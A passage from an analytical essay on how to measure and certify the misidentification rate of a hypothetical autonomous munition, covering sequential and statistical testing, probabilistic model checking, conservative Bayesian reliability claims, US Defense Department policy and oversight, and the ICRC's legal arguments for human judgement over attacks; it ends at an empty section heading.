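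Cummings's standard, that a weapon be better than a human, requires measuring the error rates of both. If crews misidentify one target in 100, then 299 trials without a misidentification show at 95% confidence that the weapon's rate is lower. This is far easier than showing that a weapon misidentifies only one target in a million. However, the crews' rate must be measured in the same scenes, and telling similar rates apart takes many more trials. If the true rates are 1% for the crews and 0.5% for the weapon, each needs about 3,700 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

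### Stopping early

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed sequential testing, in which testers check results as they come in and stop once the results are clear enough. The method compares two hypotheses, for instance that a munition fails 0.1% of the time (good) or 1% of the time (bad). The tester keeps a running score of how many times as likely the results so far would be from a bad munition as from a good one. Each failure multiplies the score by 10, because a bad munition is ten times as likely to fail. Each clean trial multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.

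To keep both kinds of mistake to about 5% or less, the tester rejects the munition when the score reaches 19 and accepts it when the score falls to 1/19. A munition without failures passes after 326 trials, and each failure adds about 255 more. Two failures in the first 185 trials end the test with a rejection.

A fixed-length test with the same error limits takes 628 trials and allows two failures. The sequential test takes roughly 400 on average for the good munition and 250 for the bad one. That is a considerable saving if every trial uses up an expensive weapon, and it also means a bad design is rejected sooner. But a tester who stops whenever the results look good, without rules like Wald's, no longer knows how often the test will give the wrong answer.

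### Wrong one time in twenty

The chance that a 95% bound is wrong is as high as one in twenty only for a weapon exactly at the limit. People often object that this is too risky for a weapon that kills, but the chance falls quickly as the weapon gets worse. A munition with a true failure rate of 1% gets through 299 trials without a failure 5% of the time. At a true rate of 2% this happens about once in 420 campaigns, and at 3% about once in 9,000. The test therefore sometimes passes a weapon that is slightly worse than it should be, but very rarely passes one that is much worse. A reviewer who still finds 5% too high can ask for 99.9% confidence, which takes 2.3 times as many trials.

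I think this reply answers the usual form of the objection, but there is a stronger one. The 95% describes the test, not the weapons that pass it. Suppose makers submit 100 munitions that all fail exactly 1% of the time, when the law or the buyer requires a lower rate. About five will pass, though none meets the requirement. The share of approved weapons that do meet it depends on how good the candidates were to begin with, which the test does not measure.

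The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance in which test scenes were sampled. If the test scenes were easier than the real ones, the bound on the failure rate can be wrong every time the test is repeated, and more trials of the same kind will not help.

### Counting failures in simulation

Engineers use simulators to look for failures that are too dangerous or expensive to look for in flight. One method, statistical model checking, combines the precise specifications of formal verification with the statistics of testing. Engineers specify a property, such as "the munition never leaves the box on the map", and run the simulator many times with random wind, positioning errors and traffic. A program checks each run against the property, and the share of runs that violate it is the estimated failure rate.

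The usual formula for the number of runs is

*n* = ln(2/*a*) / (2*m*²),

where *m* is the margin of error and *a* is the accepted chance that the estimate falls outside it. For a margin of one percentage point and a 5% chance of error, *n* is 18,445. For a margin of a tenth of a percentage point it is about 1.84 million, because the margin enters as a square.

The formula comes from statistician Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent results strays from its true value by a given amount. It holds for any failure rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most, so it requires far more runs than necessary when failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that a property fails in less than 0.1% of runs takes 2,995 clean runs under the clean-run rule, but about 1.5 million under the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality.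 Engineers can also apply the exact bound or Wald's method to simulated runs, and should do so when failures are rare.

Simulated runs cost little, so even 1.5 million may be feasible. It is harder to ensure that the simulator produces muddy lorries, low sun and road crews in about the right proportions. If it doesn't, a bound on failures in the simulator may not hold in the field.

### A certificate for black boxes

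Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose basing regulation on this kind of statistics. They address civilian systems covered by laws such as the EU's AI Act, which require high-risk systems to be safe without giving a figure for acceptable risk. Under their proposal, a public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system has to withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then estimates the failure probability by sampling, and the system passes if the estimate's upper bound is below the authority's figure.

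The separation is also attractive for weapons. Governments should decide how many misidentifications are tolerable, and Levy and Perl would make them do so publicly before anyone runs a test. The sampling doesn't require access to the system's internals, so a buyer could repeat it without the vendor's help, including after every update.

The sampling works in four steps:

1. Take a picture that the network classifies correctly and make many randomly disturbed copies of it.
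2. For each copy, record the highest score that the network gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, and if they do not, try to transform them until they do.
4. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong label's score would cross a set threshold.

The developer repeats this for many pictures of one category, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of the average.

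In an earlier comparison on the small ACAS Xu networks, the estimates came within one percentage point of exact calculations and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. That is a good result for failure rates of a few per cent. But it is no evidence about the paper's example, an automatic emergency brake with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion per operating hour, because an error of one percentage point is ten million times larger than that limit.

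The brake is a proof of concept without measured results, and the number of test pictures it would need looks out of reach. With a permitted margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10^18 pictures. A computer that checked a billion pictures every second would need more than 70 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is notoriously conservative, and that developers may have to abandon systems that are safe enough. The clean-run rule would still require about 4.6 billion pictures.

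The certificate has several other stated limits. The formal guarantee fails if the scores do not follow a bell curve, even after transformation. Random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The certificate does not cover conditions outside the agreed range, and it lapses if the conditions of use change materially. It also leaves out deliberate attacks. That is reasonable for a car but a serious omission for a weapon, because an enemy will try to fool it.

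The first step matters most for the hypothetical munition, because it selects only pictures that the network already classifies correctly. The method therefore measures how often a disturbance makes the network misclassify a picture it had right. It leaves out errors the network makes without any disturbance, such as mistaking a bus for a tank in perfect light. A reviewer would need an ordinary test record for those errors.

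### What the United States requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", including misidentification. It calls for rigorous verification of hardware and software, and for tests showing that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for input. Testers must check the system again after changes.

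The directive contains no failure rate, confidence level or number of trials. Developers could claim to have minimised failures after 59 trials without a failure or after 2,995, although at 95% confidence the first result rules out a failure rate of 5% and the second a rate of 0.1%. There is a reasonable argument for leaving the figure open, since a gun that shoots down missiles at sea and a munition used over a town should not have to meet the same failure rate, but somebody then has to set a figure for each weapon.

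The directive is under revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. The memorandum's stated purpose was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary a week later to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing. A defence bill would write some of the directive's protocols into law, according to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from NOTUS. The bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress.

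Testing can be made faster without making it worse. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared the Pentagon's policies with the practices of leading companies. It found that the companies bring complex products to market quickly by testing in repeated rounds, and that the Pentagon could test weapons faster and more effectively by doing more of this. Statistical theory partly supports this finding, because a sequential test also needs fewer trials by checking results early.

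Testing needs oversight, but in May 2025 the defence secretary ordered staff cuts at the office that oversees operational testing, according to the GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of weapon programmes under that office's oversight stayed between 237 and 266 from 2021 to 2024, then fell sharply in a single year, Defense News reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Some of the programmes had finished testing or ended. The remaining staff told the GAO that they now cover more programmes, often outside their field, and that they lack expertise in electronic warfare. The GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not report a confirmed case.

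Another GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examined how the Pentagon applies its guidelines for responsible AI. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo with six tenets, including verification and continuous monitoring. The auditors surveyed officials about ten projects, including automatic target recognition systems. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in operational use, NPR reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four told the auditors that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

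The GAO cautioned against generalising from these ten projects, out of at least 378. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the survey ran from June to August 2025, so it predates the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy to speed up its use of AI. The answers about monitoring are the most worrying for anyone who relies on measured failure rates, because without monitoring nobody adds the results of real use to the test record or notices when the failure rate starts to rise. The division responsible for the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

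### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability was also at issue in a public dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic held that frontier AI (the most capable general models) was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had already called in its January strategy for models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Good Morning America reported that the contract ended in public battles over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In April, President Trump told Time that a human would always make lethal decisions.

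Neither the claim that a model is "not reliable enough" nor the promise that a human will decide includes a failure rate, so the two positions are hard to test against each other. Anthropic could be right about a general model that chooses targets in a city and wrong about the same model identifying warships in open water. The parties would also have to agree on which weapons they meant, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

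A testable version of Anthropic's claim would specify a task, a place and a rate, for example that the model misidentifies more than one target in 1,000 when it searches for armoured vehicles among ordinary traffic. The Pentagon could try to refute it by running 2,995 trials without an error, in scenes both sides had accepted beforehand. The result would not apply to the invented munition, whose small classifier is a different kind of system and would need its own tests.

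## The case for calculating failure probability and combining it with proof

A proof about the munition's software does not cover haze in front of the camera, a gust that pushes the munition off course or an enemy who jams its satellite signal. People who favour calculating probabilities conclude that a reviewer should ask how likely a failure is, rather than whether the weapon is correct. *Stochastic modeling, analysis and verification of mission-critical software and business processes* (2015), by Gerasimou, Mason and colleagues from the University of York and the British Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, describes chance as an inherent part of military systems, however strict the development procedures. Components fail, radio links lose messages, and operators depart from the prescribed routine.

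In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that engineers should measure safety as a probability for complex or unpredictable systems, and those with AI. They contrast this with a "binary" view, in which engineers find the boundary of safe operation and then use the system confidently inside it. They think the binary view works mainly for simple, predictable systems without AI.

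In this approach, a proof makes a fault less likely in the part it covers, and trials give an estimated failure probability for the parts that nobody can prove. A calculation then combines the two into a failure probability for the whole weapon.

### How the calculation works

Engineers calculate failure probability with programs called probabilistic model checkers. According to the manual for PRISM, one of the most widely used, the user builds a precise mathematical model and states the property of interest in a formal language, and the program checks the model against the property. Storm, introduced in *A storm is Coming* (2017), works the same way.

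Suppose the invented munition must label a vehicle "tank" in three separate looks before it dives. When the vehicle is civilian, a clear look mislabels it a tank 1% of the time, and a single correct label makes the munition move on. Haze blocks one look in five, and the munition then circles and looks again.

1. **States.** The engineer lists every situation that matters: no confirmations yet, one confirmation, two confirmations, dive, and moved on.
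2. **Transition probabilities.** With no confirmations, there is a 20% chance that haze blocks the view and nothing changes. There is a 0.8% chance (1% of the remaining 80%) of a wrong confirmation, and a 79.2% chance that the munition moves on. The same numbers apply after one and two confirmations.
3. **Query.** In PRISM's language the question is `P=? [ F "dive" ]`, which asks for the probability that the munition eventually dives.
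4. **Equations.** Let *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the probability of eventually diving from zero, one and two confirmations. Each is the average of the probabilities in the states that can come next, weighted by how likely those states are:

*x*₀ = 0.2*x*₀ + 0.008*x*₁
*x*₁ = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.008*x*₂
*x*₂ = 0.2*x*₂ + 0.008

The last equation gives *x*₂ = 0.01, so *x*₁ is 0.0001 and *x*₀ is 0.000001. The munition wrongly dives at one civilian vehicle in a million. The haze does not affect the answer because a blocked look only delays the decision.

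For a realistic model, the program sets up millions of such equations and usually solves them by improving an approximate answer until it stops changing. The query is easy to change: if the munition has time for only five looks, for instance, the probability falls slightly, to 0.94 in a million.

Model checkers can allow for an enemy who does not act at random. In a Markov decision process, some steps are choices rather than random events, and the model checker finds the highest and lowest probability over all the ways of choosing. If the enemy can release smoke that raises the error rate of each look to 5%, the model checker would report a worst case of 125 in a million, and nobody would have to guess how often the enemy uses smoke. The model checker cannot allow for a tactic that the engineer left out of the model.

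### Three looks at the same bus

The model above is a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current state. It therefore gives the second look a 1% chance of being wrong, whatever caused the first mistake. But all three looks use the same camera and classifier on the same vehicle. If a bus under a tarpaulin looks like a tank the first time, it will probably look like one the next time.

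Say a tenth of the errors are common to all three looks. Then about 0.1% of civilian vehicles fool the munition every time, and the other errors, at 0.9% per look, are still independent. The probability of a wrong dive becomes

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001,

or about 1,000 in a million. Each look on its own is still wrong 1% of the time, so a test that scored single looks would not detect the difference.

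| Share of errors common to all three looks | Wrong dives per million civilian vehicles |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | about 100 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1,000 |
| All | 10,000 |

So the small number came from the independence assumption, since the classifier is equally good in every row. An engineer can easily add shared errors to the model as an extra state at the start, and PRISM solves the new equations as exactly as the old ones. But someone has to know what fraction of errors is shared. To claim two in a million, the maker would have to show that no more than about one error in 10,000 is shared. At a 1% error rate, it takes about a million looks to collect 10,000 errors.

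Extra looks do not help much either when some errors are shared. A fourth look would cut the error rate to one in 100 million if errors were independent, but the rate would stay at about one in 1,000 if a tenth of them were shared. If there are 1,000 civilian vehicles for each tank and the munitions engage every tank, the three-look model with independent errors implies that about 0.1% of strikes are wrong, compared with about half when a tenth of the errors are shared.

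Taking the looks with different sensors, such as an ordinary camera and a heat camera, is a natural but incomplete remedy. Littlewood and Rushby (2011) explain why in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Careful experiments have repeatedly shown that software versions built separately do not fail independently. Some cases are harder than others, so one version's failure is a sign that the case is hard and that the other version may fail too.

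Suppose each sensor is wrong on 0.1% of ordinary vehicles and 9.1% of difficult ones, and one vehicle in ten is difficult. Each sensor then has an overall error rate of 1%. Both sensors will be wrong on about 830 vehicles per million, even if they have no fault in common, whereas multiplying the two 1% rates would give only 100. The second sensor is still well worth having, since one sensor alone would make 10,000 errors per million vehicles.

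The inputs are uncertain even if the looks share no errors. If the error rate per look is somewhere between 0.5% and 2%, the independent model gives anything from 0.1 to 8 wrong dives per million, because the calculation cubes the error rate. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues give the model checker a range for each transition probability, calculated from recorded runs. The program then reports the worst result that any values within those ranges could produce. The US Air Force's munitions researchers partly funded the project. The worst-case result reflects the uncertainty in the inputs, which a single figure would hide. But a range for each look does not show whether the looks fail together unless the model's states record what earlier looks had in common.

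### A drone mission with 116 million states

*Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) describes a calculation for a drone that has to find a number of objects, pick them up and deposit them within a time limit. The drone fails if it makes an emergency landing, misses an object or runs out of time. The researchers got the probabilities and durations of individual actions from small simulations, then built a PRISM model of the whole mission with about 116 million states. An ordinary computer took eight minutes to build the model and five to fourteen minutes to check each property.

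The probability of completing the mission was between 0.68 and 0.76. It is a range because PRISM needed whole-number durations, so the researchers entered both the rounded-down and rounded-up values and let the program choose between them. The range does not allow for mistakes in the simulations. Small inputs matter a good deal in models like this. In a similar drone model, *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016), the gripping mechanism fails with a probability of 0.00018 per second, which adds up to about 10% over ten minutes.

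Gerasimou and colleagues use the same technique to choose between designs. Their example is an unmanned underwater vehicle whose sensors become less accurate as it speeds up. It must take at least 300 accurate measurements per 100 metres and use no more than 400 joules doing so. The program calculates both quantities for every speed and combination of sensors, discards the settings that break a requirement and picks the best one left. The vehicle can repeat the calculation during a mission if a sensor slows down or fails.

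The method is probably strongest in such uses. If the inputs are somewhat wrong, they are often wrong for every design, so the ranking may still be right. Engineers can also check a predicted success rate of about 70% with a hundred or so flights, but they can't check a predicted failure probability of one in a million this way, so a reviewer has to trust the model, including its assumptions about shared errors.

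Model size is another limit, because the number of states multiplies as components are added. Ten robots with 100 states each have 10^20 combined states. Chaki (2013), in *Probabilistic Verification of Coordinated Multi-Robot Missions*, modelled a team of mine-clearing robots and proved that, for a restricted kind of model, engineers can analyse each robot alone and combine the results.

### "Possibly perfect" software

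None of these models accounts for proof. Littlewood and Rushby account for it by asking how likely it is that a piece of software is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety.

One of them had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup was much simpler and did not depend on software. An assessor might reasonably believe, though not with certainty, that its design contained no faults.

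Call the complex system A and the simple one B. The argument runs as follows:

1. The reactor is in danger only if A and B both fail on the same occasion.
2. If B is perfect, it never fails, so a double failure requires B to be imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
4. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary from one occasion to the next. Learning that B is imperfect therefore does not make it more likely that A will fail today.
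5. The probability of a double failure is then at most *p*A × *p*B, where *p*A is the probability that A fails on a given occasion and *p*B is the probability that B is imperfect.

This multiplication is valid because whether a design is perfect does not depend on how difficult a particular occasion is. The error rates of two sensors can't be multiplied in the same way, since one difficult vehicle can cause both sensors to err.

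A program is either perfect or imperfect, but we can still give a probability to its being imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same development process might have produced and asking what share of them would be imperfect. A proof reduces that share, but not to zero, because the specification may be wrong.

The assessor does not know *p*A and *p*B exactly, and doubts about them can be linked. If the developers of both systems misunderstood what the reactor needs, both estimates are too low. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for causes common to both systems, which gives a limit of roughly *C* + *p*A × *p*B. Their worked example uses 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *p*A and 1 in 100 for *p*B, which gives about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from *C*, so better proof or more testing could reduce the total, but not below 1 in 100,000.

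The munition could use the same arrangement to stay inside its box on the map. Suppose the flight software orders a dive outside the box on one flight in 1,000. A small separate program blocks any such dive. Engineers have proved this program correct, though the reviewer still sees a 1% chance that it has a fault. The munition would then dive outside the box on at most one flight in 100,000. But both programs rely on the same navigation system. If that system gives a wrong position, undetected, on one more flight in 100,000, the total rises to at most 2 in 100,000.

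A monitor can also step in when it should not. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as bad data, but the aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. It worked as specified, but the specification was a poor test for faulty data. This kind of mistake is much less serious for the munition, since wrongly blocking a dive usually just lets a tank escape.

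Misidentification is a worse form of the Flight 903 problem, because a monitor that stops dives at buses would need a definition of a bus, which engineers don't have. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a neural network could ever count as possibly perfect for a real-world task, because its failures are too easy to find. The argument therefore works well for the rules around the classifier but gives almost no help with the classifier itself.

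### Turning confidence in a proof into a number

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that some uncertainty about a claim that a monitor is perfect is almost always unavoidable. Before any trials, even a small doubt can greatly raise the worst-case probability of failure. If a reviewer is 90% sure that software never fails, and has no idea how bad it is otherwise, the remaining 10% could all belong to software that always fails, which makes the worst-case probability of failure 10%.

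Trials without failures quickly reduce the estimated probability of failure, because software that fails often would probably have failed during them. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) calculates the size of the reduction using conservative Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with the evidence. Ordinarily the reviewer would have to supply the whole prior. In the conservative version the reviewer states only the probability *P* that the software is perfect, and the method finds the most pessimistic prior consistent with *P*.

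Strigini and Povyakalo prove that in the most pessimistic prior, all the remaining probability sits on a single failure rate *q*. After *n* trials without a failure, the expected probability of failing in the next trial is

(1 − *P*) × *q* × (1 − *q*)^*n* / [*P* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *q*)^*n*].

The method then looks for the *q* that makes this as large as possible. For example, an assessor might be 90% confident that the monitor is perfect and have seen 10,000 trials without a failure. If a faulty monitor failed once in 100 trials, a clean run that long would be practically impossible, so that case contributes almost nothing. If it failed once in a million, the clean run would be likely, but the expected failure probability would be only about 0.1 in a million. The worst case lies in between, at about one failure in 9,600 trials, where the expected failure probability is about 4 in a million.

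The trials alone, without the 90%, give an upper bound of about 300 in a million at 95% confidence. This is a confidence bound on the true failure probability, while the 4 in a million is an average over the reviewer's uncertainty about that probability, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The 4 comes from a worst case in which the monitor is either perfect or fails about 104 times in a million, and it is low because the reviewer thinks a faulty monitor is unlikely.

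The average therefore rests on the 90%, which the trials did not measure.

| Confidence before the trials that the software is perfect | Worst-case expected failure probability after 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.4 in a million |
| 90% | 4 in a million |
| 50% | 28 in a million |
| 10% | 110 in a million |

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources for the starting figure. A developer may have produced a series of similar products that turned out to have no faults, or may know what share of faults its checks usually catch. Both are hard to establish, since nobody can be certain that an earlier product had no faults, and the new one may differ from it. They also doubt that experts can guess the figure well. Weather forecasters and bookmakers are good at judging probabilities because they soon find out whether they were right, but software experts rarely do. Zhao, Littlewood and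 colleagues try to give the argument from earlier similar products a firmer mathematical basis in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*.

A prior that looks cautious can make a reviewer dangerously optimistic. A reviewer might assume that, if the monitor is faulty, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A faulty monitor would then fail half the time on average and would almost certainly have failed during the trials, so a clean run makes the reviewer far too optimistic. With the same 90% and 10,000 trials, the expected failure probability is about one in a billion, some 3,500 times lower than the conservative answer. Reviewers who receive a Bayesian figure should always ask which prior produced it.

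More recent work relaxes other assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) allows for doubt about whether the trials were independent. It finds that when no trial fails, the conservative confidence can be close to the confidence calculated by assuming independence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure in future.

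The strongest reason for estimating the probability that software is perfect is that a weapon in service for decades may be used far more times than any test programme can cover. A bound of 300 failures per million uses would allow about three failures in the next 10,000 uses, whereas software that is perfect with 90% probability has at least a 90% chance of never failing. The claim is also fragile, since one failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage, because engineers do withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails, and look for the cause. The classifier has failed on some of its test pictures, so its probability of perfection is already zero.

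### A figure for the whole weapon

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automatically combines proofs, simulated tests and assumptions. The main example is an emergency brake for a car with three distance sensors. The maker of the radar guarantees its accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the maker of the laser guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a learned camera system, has no guarantee. The software uses the middle of the three readings, which must be accurate if the radar and the laser both are, however wrong the camera is. Vin and colleagues prove this, so they can skip simulations in those conditions and use their computing time on the rest. This gives a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system at once with the same amount of computing.

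The tool adds the parts' failure probabilities to get an upper limit for the whole system. If the sensors give a wrong distance in at most 0.5% of cases and the brakes fail in at most 1%, the system fails in at most 1.5%. Unlike the multiplication in the three-look example, this addition is valid even if the failures are linked.

The tool assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, which lets it multiply their confidence levels. This assumption is fairly harmless, because two results at 95% confidence give about 90.3% together, while adding the two 5% doubts, which doesn't require independence, gives 90%. The gap between simulation and reality matters far more, and Vin and colleagues leave it to future work. They also assume, without testing it, that full braking works at least 99% of the time, so the guarantee for the whole car cannot exceed 99%, however good the other evidence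 is.

The munition would have a similar weak point in identifying vehicles. If it dives outside its box on at most 2 flights in 100,000 and misidentifies a vehicle on at most 1 in 1,000, the probability of either failure is at most 102 in 100,000 per flight. More proof about the box would barely lower that limit.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a scheme that deals with the learned part directly. It has two steps:

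1. Engineers analyse and test the whole system, largely in simulation, to find out how its parts affect one another and which errors matter.
2. They analyse the learned component in detail and calculate a statistical guarantee for it, of the form "the error rate is below this figure with at least this confidence". The guarantees for the parts then feed into a claim about the whole.

They do not expect to get a useful guarantee from a neural network alone, so they add a monitor that compares each new input with past ones. The monitor groups recorded examples by similarity and notes whether the network's answers were right in each group. It accepts a decision if the new input falls into a group with good results and rejects it if the group had bad ones. If the monitor rejected a decision, the munition would not dive.

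The scheme is more a plan than a finished method, because Bensalem and colleagues leave the formula for combining its guarantees to future work. It also needs a lot of data. Showing with 95% confidence that one group's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 examples without an error, so 100 groups would need about 300,000.

*Science of Safe AI*, the report of a 2025 workshop supported by the US National Science Foundation, describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible than worst-case proofs for complex systems. It warns that such guarantees can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice. It also says that combining them with traditional verification is difficult when a system contains both AI and ordinary software.

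A traditional proof about one part of a weapon usually assumes that the other parts always work correctly. An engineer can prove that a munition dives only at vehicles its classifier has confirmed three times, but the proof would still hold on a flight where the classifier wrongly confirmed a bus three times. To calculate how often that happens, the engineer needs the classifier's misidentification rate and has to account for errors that the three confirmations share.

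## The case that no guarantee replaces human judgement about an attack

Proofs, tests and calculations produce statements about a weapon, but the law of war mostly regulates attacks. The ICRC holds that people must judge each attack themselves, however good the statements about the weapon are. It set out this position in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, published in October 2025. (IHL is international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war.) The ICRC has since reissued the paper with a summary and editorial changes.

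### Judging every possible strike before launch

In the ICRC's view, machines may carry out technical tasks, such as comparing a vehicle's shape with a stored profile, but the people who plan and launch an attack must decide whether it is lawful and whether the machine is good enough for it. They remain accountable for both decisions, so commanders can consult a test record but can't use it in place of their own judgement.

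The person who launches the munition does not choose which vehicle it strikes, and probably won't know which one it will hit, or when and where. Since nobody can judge a strike after launch, the ICRC holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, though it admits that lawyers disagree about this. On its reading, the commander must make sure in advance that "any and all possible strikes" would be lawful, whatever triggers them, over the whole area and period of use, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings.

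Correct identification is only part of what the commander has to judge. Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A classifier gives the same label to a tank in a field and a tank outside a clinic, but a strike on the second could be unlawful. The value of destroying a tank also changes during a battle.

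Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, so the lawfulness of using the munition can depend on what else is available. The ICRC argues that they may have to use another weapon if it would reduce civilian harm, for instance by letting a person look first and cancel. Suppose the munition misidentifies one target in 10,000, but the same unit has a drone that sends pictures to an operator, who would catch half of those mistakes. Launching the munition might then be unlawful. If the enemy jams the drone's radio link, launching the munition might be lawful, even though its failure rate has not changed. This seems to be the ICRC's best argument that no failure rate can be enough on its own, because it would hold even if the rate were known exactly.

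Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2026) that demands for human control over every attack amount to a ban in disguise. He says they would rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades, and perhaps ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads. This is a good objection to groups such as Human Rights Watch, which want a person to control each attack as it happens. It has less force against the ICRC, which requires judgement at activation and the ability to intervene only as far as that is feasible. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over open sea can meet that standard.

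### What the sensor cannot show

The ICRC's other main claim is that legal status is hard to reduce to a formula. In its example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities and becomes a lawful target for as long as that lasts, but one who steals them to sell remains protected. The two thefts could look identical on camera, so a better classifier would not help tell them apart.

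Surrender can also be hard to recognise, because some states take a white flag as an offer to surrender and others only as a request to talk. A soldier laying down a rifle can look, to a sensor, much like one about to raise it. A person's status can change within seconds. Additional Protocol I presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. For these reasons the ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

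A soldier with only the same camera picture could not tell the two thieves apart either. People often do better because they have other information, such as a conversation with a local or an earlier patrol's report, and because they can wait. Engineers could build a machine that holds fire when in doubt, but it would still need a way to detect the doubt.

The argument is much weaker for tanks. The ICRC itself says that the military contribution of objects like tanks and warships varies less with context, and it would let autonomous weapons attack them under strict conditions. But the munition could still attack a tank whose crew has climbed out to surrender, and this would not count as a misidentification because the classifier labelled the tank correctly.

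### How far the passage on swarms reaches

Complex swarms are groups of weapons that coordinate with one another and may behave in ways that nobody designed. In its paper, the ICRC writes that nobody can know their performance absolutely, and that predictions will have to rest on "probability distributions tied to anticipated environmental inputs". It finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of such a system, as the law requires. It concludes that "such machine learning-based AWS [autonomous weapon systems] would likely be indiscriminate by nature". If that is right, armies could not lawfully use them anywhere.

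Machine learning first appears in that paragraph's conclusion. Read narrowly, the conclusion covers only swarms that use machine learning, since "such" refers back to the swarms. Read broadly, it covers every weapon with learned software that engineers can describe only statistically, which would include the invented munition and practically every other weapon with a learned classifier.

The wide reading has some support. The ICRC recommends a ban on unpredictable weapons and lists those that incorporate machine learning, along with certain swarms, as likely examples. But other parts of the paper favour the narrow reading. The summary says only that opacity "potentially" makes a weapon indiscriminate, and its example is software that keeps changing after activation. The ICRC also asks users to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and a well-supported probability can surely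 provide that. So the passage probably does not rule out the munition, which flies alone and whose classifier is fixed before launch.

The conclusion seems a bit hasty even for swarms. Engineers might prove that no member of a swarm can strike outside a stated stretch of sea, although they can't predict any member's path. That proof would show that the swarm's effects are limited to that area, but not that the swarm can be directed at a specific military objective within it.

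A separate ICRC passage on opaque weapons is a bigger problem for the munition. The ICRC says that if users cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's output, using it is "tantamount to blind firing". It counts knowing how the sensors work, how the target profile is defined, and what errors to expect as part of understanding. A classifier score triggers the munition's dive, and nobody can say exactly which features of a picture produce a high score. The makers could fully meet the requirement about sensors and, by testing, partly meet the one about errors. The ICRC leaves open whether a score is a sufficient definition of a target.

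### An average rate and a single street

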